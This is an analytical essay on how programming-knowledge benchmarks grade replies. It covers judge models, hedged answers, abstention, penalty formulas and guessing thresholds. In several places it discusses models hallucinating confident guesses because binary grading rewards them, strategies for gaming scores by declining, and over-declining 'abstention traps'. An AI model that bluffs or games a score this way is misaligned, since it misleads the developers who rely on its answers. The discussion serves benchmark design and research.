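A harder case is a disclaimer followed by a single guess, such as "I don't know, but perhaps pycache_prefix=PATH". AA-Omniscience's prompt does not cover it. By analogy with the fake-barns example, the reply should be marked not attempted whether the guess is right or wrong, so a model would gain nothing by guessing after a disclaimer. But a judge might instead mark a right guess correct because the reply contains the full reference answer. If the judge still marked wrong guesses not attempted, a model could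 gain from guessing after a disclaimer without risking an incorrect mark. Such replies are probably uncommon, because AA-Omniscience instructs models to give just the answer and to say clearly if they do not know it.

Yeh and colleagues remove the problem by telling their judge to ignore expressions of confidence. The judge must grade any attempt, "even random guesses", as correct or incorrect, and only an empty reply or an abstention as not attempted. They need a grade that does not depend on tone because they compare how confident a reply sounds with whether it is right. But their prompt creates a different loophole. It accepts a reply that "matches, implies or covers" the correct answer, and a reply that names two candidates arguably covers the right one.

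In *Cortex*, some hedges never reach the judge. A program first extracts the explicitly marked final answer from the reply or, if there is none, the last non-empty line, and passes only that to the judge. If a model writes "I'm not certain" on one line and "pycache_prefix=PATH" on the next, the judge receives only the option and marks it correct. If the lines are reversed, the judge receives only the caveat and will probably return not attempted.

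### Why not attempted does not mean abstention

A model abstains when it declines to answer, while "not attempted" is a grade that a judge assigns by comparing texts. Either can occur without the other. Under SimpleQA's definition, the reply "pycache_prefix" can be graded not attempted even though the model was plainly trying to answer. In one of SimpleQA's examples, the model says that it does not know the exact names of Obama's children but that there are three. This response declines the question but is still graded incorrect, because Obama has two children.

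The difference between abstaining and answering incompletely matters most when few replies are graded not attempted. In SimpleDevQA's results on the difficult questions, the share was at most 2.1 percent for 19 of the 21 models, so a handful of incomplete answers could account for much of the total. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest share, 14 percent, and *From Conversation to Evaluation* concludes that this model tends to abstain when it is uncertain. That is probably right, since one model is unlikely to produce so many incomplete answers when similar models produce hardly any. To confirm it, someone would have to read the replies or ask the judge separately whether the model declined.

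Shares of not attempted replies are therefore not comparable across benchmarks. A model that often says "I don't know, but it could be X or Y" would have a higher share on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA, and so look more cautious there, even if it behaved the same way on both.

### Matching code

SimpleQA's prompt tells the judge to ignore capitalisation, punctuation and the order of items, and to forgive misspelt personal names. This leniency makes sense for trivia but would be a mistake with code. Python's lower-case -x option skips the first line of a program and is unrelated to -X. A misspelling can be just as serious. Python accepts unknown -X values, so a developer who typed "pycache_prefx" would see no error message, and the compiled files would stay where they were.

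SimpleQA accepts a number that agrees with the reference answer to its last significant figure. If the reference answer for a paper's citation count is "120k", then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. Any rule that treats software versions as quantities fails, because 3.1 and 3.10 are the same number but different releases of Python, about twelve years apart. The prompt by Jackson and colleagues therefore requires versions, section numbers and other numeric identifiers to match exactly.

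The example is the NumPy question whose reference answer is 1.5.0. A reply of "1.5" is graded incorrect. This is defensible, since the question asks for a version in the form x.y.z, and "NumPy 1.5" could mean a series of releases that includes 1.5.1. But the reason given in the prompt is odd, because it calls the reply "correct but incomplete", which is almost the definition of partially correct. A model that knows the release but leaves off the final zero gets the same grade as one that names a release from years later.

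Names that a programmer is free to choose get the opposite treatment. Under AA-Omniscience's prompt, answers are equivalent if they differ only in placeholders or variable names. The prompt includes pycache_prefix=DIR as an example of a correct reply. To apply the rule, the judge has to distinguish the free parts of an answer from the fixed ones. An answer can use DIR in place of PATH, but not cache_prefix in place of pycache_prefix. In the Python line "for item in items", the programmer chooses "item" and "items", while "for" and "in" are fixed. A judge with knowledge of Python will make this distinction easily. With an obscure command-line tool, the judge may have as little knowledge as the model it is grading, and placeholders are not always capitalized.

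The CodeSimpleQA and SimpleDevQA papers give no comparable rules for code. The benchmarks' judges presumably handle most of these cases sensibly, but a reader cannot tell whether either would accept "1.5" when the reference answer is "1.5.0".

### How often judges are wrong

Wei and colleagues did not formally study their judge, but they read 300 replies, 100 of each grade, and disagreed with two of its grades. If the replies were a random sample, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 2.4 percent. The equal share of not attempted replies is a strength of the sample, but most of them were probably plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

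In their check with human answers, 15 of the 56 answers that the judge marked incorrect were right, or about a quarter. This is compatible with the more favorable earlier result. The judge wrongly rejected only about 1.6 percent of the right answers (15 of 959), but the people in this check made so few errors that these rejections were a large share of the answers marked incorrect. At the same rejection rate, such mistakes would be about 1 percent of the apparent errors of a model that is right 40 percent of the time, and that share will grow as models improve.

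For SimpleDevQA, the judge is GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. *From Conversation to Evaluation* reports that it agreed with human graders on 91 percent of replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by luck. If 90 percent of replies are correct, a judge that marks everything correct without reading it will agree with people 90 percent of the time. The formula is

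κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if both graders handed out grades at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the lazy judge gets 0. SimpleDevQA's two figures imply that p_e was about 0.47. The judge therefore beat chance by 0.44 out of a possible 0.53.

A kappa above 0.8 counts as strong agreement by the usual conventions, but the paper does not report how many replies the human graders read or which grades they disputed. If the sample resembled the main results, only about 2 percent of its replies were not attempted, and the judge could have misgraded all of them and still reached 91 percent agreement. The figure therefore mainly reflects how well the judge distinguishes correct from incorrect replies, and provides very little evidence of how well it distinguishes either from not attempted.

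The judge's settings also allow some randomness, so it may grade the same reply differently a second time. SimpleDevQA averages three runs of each experiment to reduce this variation, but averaging does not help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

Agreement also depends on who does the checking. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers each graded 235 replies that GPT-4o had marked correct or incorrect. GPT-4o agreed with one of them 90.2 percent of the time (kappa 0.81) and with the other 86.0 percent (kappa 0.73). The four-point difference suggests that some disagreement comes from unclear cases, which careful readers grade differently.

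For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge after comparing it with three other models, including GPT-5, because its grades were closest to human grades, though they do not report how close. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the benchmark, so it graded its own replies. Short reference answers leave little room for a judge to favour its own replies, but they report no test for this bias. They repeated the evaluation ten times for several models and found that scores barely changed, which shows that the process is consistent but does not rule out a judge that misreads a certain kind of reply every time.

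CodeSimpleQA provides the least evidence. Yang and colleagues do not name their judge model or compare its grades with human ones, although they acknowledge that a judge may be biased towards certain styles of response. They also trained their own model using rewards based on a judge's grades. If the same judge graded the benchmark, that model may have learned both facts about programming and what the judge accepts.

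### Which errors judges make

Studies of judges on other short-answer tasks suggest that the type of answer matters a great deal. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) compared GPT-5's grades with those of a simple program that checked whether two whole numbers were equal. They agreed on 99.31 percent of about 70,000 replies. GPT-5 was more lenient than the program in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the other 132. The program could not find a final answer in another quarter of the replies, which may have been harder for GPT-5 to grade as well. Port numbers and exit codes should be about as easy to grade as whole numbers if the judge is told that they must match exactly.

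Answers in words are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people checked a judge's grades for GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation. The judge agreed with them on 88.3 percent of the answers, but its errors were strongly biased toward rejection. It wrongly accepted 0.9 percent of the answers and wrongly rejected 10.8 percent, in some cases because an answer was true but not specific enough. GPT-4o was right 62 percent of the time by the judge's count and 72 percent by the human count. The judge could choose only between correct and incorrect, so it had no separate grade for a true but vague answer.

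A judge that can choose a grade between correct and incorrect may overuse it. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of what models remember about their users, DeepSeek-R1 misgraded about 6 percent of 1,543 replies when used as a judge. Its most common mistake, made 30 times, was to grade a wrong answer as incomplete. This would be harmless on a benchmark that gives wrong and incomplete answers the same grade, but under SimpleDevQA's definitions it would turn incorrect answers into non-attempts and make the graded model look more cautious than it is.

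The two studies show that a judge's overall agreement can be high even when its errors at this boundary amount to several points. They do not show which way the programming benchmarks are biased, because neither used programming questions and their judges erred in opposite directions. None of the three programming benchmarks separately reports its judge's accuracy on not attempted replies. A useful check would be to have people regrade a few hundred replies selected for being hedged or incomplete, since a random sample contains few of them.

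Some researchers use several judges instead of one. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models from different companies and has each explain its verdict in writing. The explanations can reveal problems that a single-letter grade would not. During development, the team noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the list of accepted answers.

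A vote helps when judges make different mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake they share, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out. Judges that rely on the same reference answer share its omissions. If the stored answer to the Spring question is JdbcTemplate alone, three judges that follow their instructions will probably all reject JdbcClient. Removing the reference answer is no remedy, because judges without one tend to accept too many wrong answers.

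## Why declining differs from answering wrongly

Judges would face fewer borderline cases if they had only two grades, correct and not correct. Benchmark designers keep a separate grade for non-attempts because they think that declining a question is better than answering it wrongly. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A wrong answer can cause harm that a non-answer does not.
2. A model has some information about whether it knows the answer.
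3. Scores influence how developers train models and which models people choose.
4. So a score that gives errors and abstentions the same credit encourages guessing, which does avoidable harm.

Scoring alone is enough to encourage guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, even if the model can't tell which of its answers are likely to be right. A penalty for errors can lead a model to withhold only its doubtful answers if it has this self-knowledge. Without it, the model could only answer everything or nothing. Models seem to have some, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence affects whether a model answers.

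People use this argument to support two conclusions. The first is that benchmarks should count abstentions separately from errors. The second, stronger conclusion is that an abstention should score higher than an error, which requires a judgement about how bad each outcome is.

When Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA for the 2026 version of their paper, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and 76.8 percent wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 percent correctly and 20.8 percent wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, but for every hundred questions it gave 4.6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. Reporting right and wrong answers separately shows this difference without requiring a choice of penalty for errors.

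GPT-5-mini is the better model only if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. Most people would probably agree that it does, but other pairs of models are closer. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines for its models ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it has no numbers. Wei and colleagues describe the choice of penalty as "somewhat arbitrary". For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues subtract as much for an error as they add for a correct answer. They argue that the resulting score reflects how useful a model is in practice, but they did not measure how much errors harm users.

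Counting abstentions separately still requires deciding which replies count as abstentions. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) distinguishes declining for lack of confidence from refusing because a policy forbids the answer, and proposes leaving policy refusals to safety benchmarks. Programming questions can prompt both kinds of reply. For example, a model may know which option makes a network scanner disguise its address but refuse to say for security reasons. A judge with three grades would mark the reply as not attempted, so the model would appear not to know the answer.

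### What a false fact costs a programmer

The harm from a false programming fact depends largely on how soon the developer notices the error. The false statements in this table are invented, but the facts beside them are real.

| False statement | Fact | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Python strings have a contains() method | Python uses the keyword "in" instead | Python reports an error when it runs the line |
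| Requests, a Python library for web access, gives up on a silent server after 30 seconds | It sets no time limit unless the programmer does | The program works until a server stops responding, then hangs |
| By default, Python 3.11 won't unpack a tar archive's files outside the chosen folder | This became the default in Python 3.14 | A malicious archive can overwrite other files |
| A certain package does the job (the model has made up its name) | No such package exists | The installation fails, or installs whatever someone has since uploaded under that name |

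The developer loses a minute or two to the first mistake. In a language such as Java, the compiler would catch it before the program ran. The mistakes about the time limit and the archive are worse because nothing prompts the developer to look for them. A developer who had been told "I don't know" would probably have opened the documentation and found the right answer.

An invented package name can go from harmless to dangerous without any change in the model's answer. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, under a name nobody has taken. Until someone registers the invented name, the install command fails. If an attacker notices that models keep suggesting the name and registers it, the same command downloads the attacker's code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

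These examples show that wrong answers can do harm that non-answers do not, but not how much harm the average wrong answer does, which is what a penalty should reflect. The papers introducing CodeSimpleQA, SimpleDevQA and AA-Omniscience do not measure that average harm, and each benchmark gives a wrong method name and a wrong security default the same grade.

Wrong answers may matter unusually little in programming, because a developer can test a half-remembered function name in seconds, whereas a doctor cannot test a half-remembered dose. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can do this without involving the developer. Suppose that testing a guess takes ten seconds and finding the answer in the documentation takes three minutes. A guess then saves time on average if it has more than about a 1 in 18 chance of being right. Penalizing a model for such guesses would make it less useful.

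This is a good objection to large penalties for facts that fail visibly, but not for facts that fail silently. If a wrong default takes four hours to track down and a right answer still saves three minutes, guessing is worthwhile only if the guess is almost 99 percent likely to be right. Tests help less here than one might expect, because developers base them on their own beliefs. Someone who thinks that Requests times out after 30 seconds has no reason to test what happens when a server never replies. In Python, even a call to a missing function can go unnoticed for months if it is in code that runs only when, say, a payment fails.

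The right penalty therefore depends on the question. More than half of SimpleDevQA's questions concern APIs and frameworks, where many errors are wrong names that fail quickly, so a large penalty on every question would be hard to defend. A much larger penalty could be reasonable for a benchmark about security settings.

### Right-or-wrong grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, is the best-known argument that scoring encourages guessing. The paper compares a language model to a student who bluffs on an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models are always taking a test, whereas people learn outside school that bluffing has consequences.

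A grader is binary if it gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Whatever a test-taker believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero and abstaining is never the best choice. A model asked for an unfamiliar port number could pick one of the 65,535 possibilities at random and still do better on average than one that declined. If two models know the same things, the one that guesses when uncertain will therefore have a higher expected score on every binary benchmark than the one that admits uncertainty.

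Of ten benchmarks that featured on four popular leaderboards in June 2025, nine used binary grading. One of them, SWE-bench, tests whether models can fix real software problems, and it gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a patch that doesn't work. The exception was WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors, so "I don't know" could easily score below a hallucination.

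Ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their prominence. Kalai and colleagues note that HELM, the framework behind one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of tests, and that "I don't know" is the correct answer in some of them. Scoring practice has also begun to change. The 2026 version of their paper cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a net score that subtracts a point for each error.

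Whether binary grading makes models guess more is a harder question, and Kalai and colleagues tested part of it with a simple way to reduce hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The table gives their results when the model was not told how errors would be scored. The penalty score counts each error as −1.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Penalty score | Penalty score with check |
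|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if they used the penalty score instead. The experiment does not show how often developers have made such choices based on accuracy.

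Evidence about training is more direct. Ravikumar distinguishes the rewards used to train a model from the scores people use to choose among finished models. He cites an experiment in which rewarding models for right answers to school mathematics problems made them more likely to call software tools that were not available, although the problems involved no tools. He also cites a comparison in which training for reasoning worsened abstention by 24 percent on average, though this figure is rough because it comes from only two pairs of models. Both results fit the idea that rewarding only right answers teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer.

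Regardless of incentives, a model may also give a false answer because it can't tell that it doesn't know the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the 2025 preprint names both causes but does not separate them empirically. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which left 63 percent of SimpleQA unanswered, when most prominent benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Developers can evidently choose caution even when it lowers accuracy somewhat, so binary grading seems to be only one of several causes of false answers.

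### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues don't think that more hallucination benchmarks will solve the problem, because the many existing benchmarks that favour guessing would outweigh them. They propose instead that each question in the popular benchmarks include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. The instruction would also state the scoring, in which a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which the 2026 version corrects to 3.

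Error penalties are an old idea, but telling the model about them is new. A hidden penalty favors models that abstain often when it is high and models that answer often when it is low, so the designer's choice of penalty can decide the ranking. If the question states the penalty, one model can be best at every level by adjusting how often it answers. Designers then don't have to agree on how bad an error is, because they can test several penalties, including zero, where the model is told to make its best guess.

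In 2026, Kalai and colleagues named such questions "open rubric" and tested them on the same four models. They offered credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which should make no difference to a model that maximizes its expected score. All four models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75 and 90 percent, every model without the consistency check scored lower than it would have by declining every question.

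With open rubrics, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. Models could not abstain at zero penalty, so the researchers replaced the check there with a prompt to pick the better of two answers. Picking between two answers tends to raise accuracy regardless of how well a model abstains, so the gain at zero is weak evidence of better abstention.

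Small models responded far less sensibly to stated thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered abstention by 0.8 points, when it should have raised it. Without the instruction, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. For up to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the model, a model's decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. For example, it might decline a question at a threshold of 50 percent and answer it at 90.

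Larger models may do better, as the four in the open-rubric experiment did, but Moon's results are a reason to interpret abstention rates cautiously. A model may abstain because the prompt mentions abstaining, without weighing the penalty. Jackson and colleagues tell every model taking AA-Omniscience that it is better to abstain than to answer wrongly, so some of the caution they measure may be a response to that statement and might disappear in ordinary use. Similarly, according to Moon's summary, *I-CALM* (2026), which states payoffs in the prompt of an unmodified model, found that models reacted much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

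Developers could also have commercial reasons to ignore cautious scores. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* argues that users would abandon a chatbot that declined even 30 percent of their queries. It calls 30 percent a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis of uncertain facts in training data. That is doubtful, because people ask about common facts much more often than about facts that appeared once in the training text. Still, if users prefer confident replies, changing the benchmarks will not remove developers' reason to supply them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users seldom state how confident they want a model to be, which makes open-rubric questions less realistic than ordinary ones.

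### Labelled guesses

A developer who asks how to move Python's compiled files might find "I'm not sure, but try pycache_prefix" more useful than "I don't know". The guess gives the developer a term to search for, and the caveat makes clear that it may be wrong. Human experts often answer this way. A scoring system that pushes models to decline could discourage some useful replies.

A label such as "I'm not sure" helps the developer only if the model uses it selectively, rather than before every answer. But because SimpleQA's grading ignores hedges, labelling only real guesses doesn't raise a model's score.

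One could ask the model how confident it is in each answer, as a percentage, and compare this with how often it is right. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, reports the mismatch as a calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show why this figure can't replace a count of errors. A model that always states 0 percent confidence has a perfect calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible one if they are all correct. They add that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from people who disregard warnings.

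Labelled guesses, such as "I would guess", are a reason to have more than three grades, and Kalai and colleagues agree that benchmarks should find a way to handle them. But they don't justify merging abstentions with errors, because a developer who values a labelled guess above silence can still have reason to prefer silence to an unlabelled mistake.

### Models that can search

One objection to rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" is that coding assistants can now usually search documentation, so a model that lacks a fact should look it up. On this view, benchmarks that ban search test models under conditions that developers rarely use.

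But search sometimes fails, and then the model must still guess or decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about binary grading applies equally to models with search. Even when a search succeeds, the model can answer wrongly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that models may misread what they retrieve, or fail to resolve a conflict between two sources or between a source and their own stored knowledge. Software documentation makes such conflicts likely, since the page for one version of a library can contradict the page for the next.

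A model also has to detect when it needs to search. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with poor awareness of its own knowledge will search when it has no need to and answer from memory when it should search. They suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit work with tools. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, answered only 16 percent of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26 percent, which works out at about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 62 or so. If it had been able to search, it would have had good reason to do so for most of those 62.

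AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, so it does not test whether a model that declines without search would use search at the right moments, though that is reasonable to expect. For a developer choosing an assistant with search, the objection is therefore at least half right. The developer needs an assistant that looks things up when it should, and a score for declining is only indirect evidence of that.

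### Negative marking and willingness to take risks

Exam boards had to deal with guessing long before AI developers did. Kalai and colleagues list several exams that penalize wrong answers or used to, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. These exams include the rule in their instructions, as open-rubric questions do.

Critics of negative marking often complain that it rewards boldness as well as knowledge. On the old SAT, a wrong answer to a question with five options lost a quarter of a point, so a blind guess gained nothing on average. A student who could rule out one option had a one in four chance of guessing right, and gained an average of 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/4) = 1/16 of a point by guessing. Over 80 such questions, a bold student who guessed would finish about five points ahead of an equally knowledgeable but timid student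 who left them blank.

The same could happen to models. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same confidence in each answer, but one answers whenever its confidence is above 50 percent and the other only when it reaches 90 percent. With a penalty of 1, the first model will score higher. A reader might mistake the higher score for greater knowledge, when it results only from a lower threshold for answering.

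Dropping the penalty does not solve this, because accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses. GPT-5-mini was 4.6 points less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA questions with no stated scoring rule. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and scored 21.8 percent to o4-mini's 20.2 percent, so its lower accuracy had come from guessing less often. A benchmark meant to measure knowledge alone should therefore tell models to answer every question, and measure their caution in a separate run with a stated penalty.

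A student's nerves are usually irrelevant to what an exam is meant to measure, so it seems unfair to mark someone down for them. But a model's tendency to present guesses as answers affects everyone who uses it, and developers can change it by training, so it is reasonable to measure it. The complaint about exams is therefore a good reason not to call a penalty score a measure of knowledge, but a much weaker reason not to use one.

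### Models that always decline

A model that declines every question never makes an error, but no developer would use it. Under a penalty score it gets zero, which is more than many real models get. A critic could fairly object to a score that ranks a useless model above a useful one.

The problem can arise in training as well as on leaderboards. Suppose developers train a model by sampling several replies to each question and reinforcing those with the highest rewards. If errors lose points and the model is usually wrong at first, it may learn to decline instead. Once every sampled reply is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, so training no longer favours any reply over the others. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and proposes a fix. It notes that several other teams have encountered an "abstention trap", although some have trained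 models successfully with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

A model that declines every question scores zero, so it outranks only models whose wrong answers, at the chosen penalty, outweigh their right ones. Those models may be worse than no model for a developer who acts on every reply without checking, but they may be very useful to one who tests each suggestion. In the second case, the ranking is a sign that the penalty is too high for that use. Counting right, wrong and declined answers separately removes the risk of being misled, because a model that always declines then shows an accuracy of zero.

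## How three counts become one score

A benchmark that counts right, wrong and declined answers separately gives each model three numbers, but a leaderboard can sort by only one. Benchmark designers have combined the three counts in several ways. The choice of formula can change which of two models ranks higher, and the confidence a model needs before guessing improves its expected score varies widely between formulas.

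### The formulas

Let c be the number of replies that the judge grades correct, i the number it grades incorrect, and n the number it grades not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly:

accuracy = c / (c + i + n).

Correct given attempted leaves out the non-attempts:

correct given attempted = c / (c + i).

Wei and colleagues compare these two measures to recall and precision, which researchers use to assess search engines. A search engine has high recall if it finds most of the relevant documents, and high precision if most of the documents it finds are relevant. The F-score combines accuracy and correct given attempted by taking their harmonic mean, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

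F-score = 2 / [(c + i + n)/c + (c + i)/c] = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

A harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model needs to do fairly well on both to get a high F-score. Very different models can still get the same F-score. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 30 right, while another attempts only 23 but gets 80 percent of them right. Both have an F-score of about 30, although the first gave 70 wrong answers and the second about five.

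The penalty score subtracts a fixed amount k for each wrong answer:

penalty score = (c − k × i) / (c + i + n).

With k = 0 this is just accuracy. With k = 1, multiplied by 100, it is the net score that AA-Omniscience uses:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + n).

AA-Omniscience also counts partially correct replies, p, so the denominator becomes c + i + p + n. A partially correct reply scores zero, the same as an abstention.

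The last measure is AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + n).

The denominator is the number of replies that were not correct, so the rate measures how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong, especially because other researchers use the same name for that share. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, divides wrong answers by attempted answers, which gives 1 minus correct given attempted.

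The two definitions can rank the same models in opposite orders. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia. By their definition, GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 45 percent and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, had one of 48 percent. But GPT-4o declined 4 percent of the questions, while the Llama model declined 83 percent. AA-Omniscience's formula, applied to the same results, gives GPT-4o a rate of about 91 percent and the Llama model about 9 percent.

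### When guessing pays

The guessing threshold of a score is the probability of being right above which answering raises a model's expected score. To find it, suppose a model has one question left and has c right answers, i wrong answers and n non-attempts on the others. Its candidate answer to the last question is right with probability q, and it can give that answer or decline.

With N questions in total, accuracy is c/N if the model declines and (c + q)/N on average if it answers, so the threshold is 0.

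For correct given attempted, declining leaves the score at c/(c + i). Answering adds one attempt and, on average, q right answers, so the expected score is (c + q)/(c + i + 1). Answering is better if

(c + q)(c + i) > c(c + i + 1).

Most of the terms cancel, leaving q(c + i) > c, or q > c/(c + i). The threshold is the model's current correct-given-attempted score, because adding a number to a set raises the average only if the number is above the average.

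Accuracy on attempted questions rewards a model for declining any question on which its chance of being right is below its current average, and that average rises as it declines more. A model that is right on 70 percent of its attempts can raise its score by declining questions on which it has a 60 percent chance. If its average rises to, perhaps, 75 percent, it can then gain by declining questions on which it has a 70 percent chance. It can continue until it attempts only the question it is surest of, and score 100 percent if that answer is right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a general factuality benchmark, reports both overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions, and points out that the first favours guessing and the second favours hedging.

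The F-score falls between these extremes. If the model declines the last question, its F-score is 2c/D, where D = 2c + 2i + n + 1. If it answers, the question counts twice in the denominator instead of once, so the expected F-score is 2(c + q)/(D + 1). Answering is better if

2(c + q) × D > 2c × (D + 1),

which simplifies to q > c/D. Since 2c/D is the F-score with the question declined, the threshold is exactly half that F-score. A model with an F-score of 40 percent gains by giving any answer that has more than a 20 percent chance of being right.

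Wei and colleagues also examined this problem, which they credit to Adam Kalai, and proved a weaker result. They show in an appendix that guessing with a 50 percent chance of being right always raises the expected F-score. This is correct, since guessing helps whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the F-score, and half the F-score cannot exceed 50 percent. But they do not derive that threshold, so a reader could easily conclude that it is 50 percent. For GPT-4o, which had an F-score of 38.4 on SimpleQA in 2024, it was about 19 percent. Weak models can therefore raise their expected F-scores by guessing at much lower confidence than the appendix suggests. The threshold rises as models improve, reaching 45 percent at an F-score of 90.

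With a penalty of k, a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one takes away k. The expected gain from answering is

q − k(1 − q),

which is positive if q > k/(1 + k). The threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 80 percent for a penalty of 4 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. The penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose is the same relation solved for k. Neither c, i nor n appears in the result, so the threshold stays fixed whatever the model did on the other questions. This is why Wei and colleagues say that a penalty score has no loophole, unlike the F-score.

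AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate has no useful confidence threshold for answering. Suppose that before the last question, M replies were not correct, and i of those were wrong answers. If the model declines the last question, the rate is i/(M + 1). If it answers wrongly, the rate is higher, at (i + 1)/(M + 1). If it answers correctly, the question is not counted in the denominator and the rate is i/M, which is also higher than for declining as long as i is at least 1. Declining therefore gives the lowest rate even if the model is certain of the answer.

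For example, a model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50 percent. If it also declined 20 of the questions it had answered correctly, its rate would fall to 20/60, or 33 percent, even though it would give just as many wrong answers and fewer right ones.

The table collects the results. Its last column gives the score of a model that declines every question.

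| Measure | Formula | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Score for always declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + n) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + i) | Its current value | Undefined (0/0) |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + n) | Half its current value | 0 |
| Penalty score | (c − k × i) / (c + i + n) | k / (1 + k) | 0 |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + n) | 50% | 0 |
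| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | i / (i + p + n) | Never | 0, the best possible |

An invented model shows how much these thresholds matter. Suppose that its confidence always equals its real chance of being right, and that its confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across 100 questions. The best strategy then depends entirely on the score:

| Score to maximise | Answers when confidence is above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
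|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| F-score | 27% | 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Net score | 50% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Penalty score, k = 9 | 90% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 90 |

The model has the same knowledge in every row. Moving from accuracy to the F-score removes almost half of its wrong answers and only four right ones, because most of the answers it withholds are guesses with very little chance of being right. Moving from the net score to a penalty of 9 removes another 12 wrong answers, but also 28 right ones.

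### Two pairs of models

The same disagreements between scores occur with real models. The first pair in the next table, both long out of date, comes from Wei and colleagues' original 2024 SimpleQA results. The second pair comes from the results on SimpleDevQA's difficult questions reported in *From Conversation to Evaluation*. All figures except the net scores are percentages. The net scores and hallucination rates are calculated from the published shares, counting partial answers as not attempted.

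| | GPT-4o-mini (SimpleQA) | Claude 3 Haiku (SimpleQA) | GPT-4o (SimpleDevQA) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (SimpleDevQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.6 | 5.1 | 61.9 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect | 90.5 | 19.6 | 37.3 | 32.4 |
| Not attempted | 0.9 | 75.3 | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| Correct given attempted | 8.7 | 20.6 | 62.4 | 62.3 |
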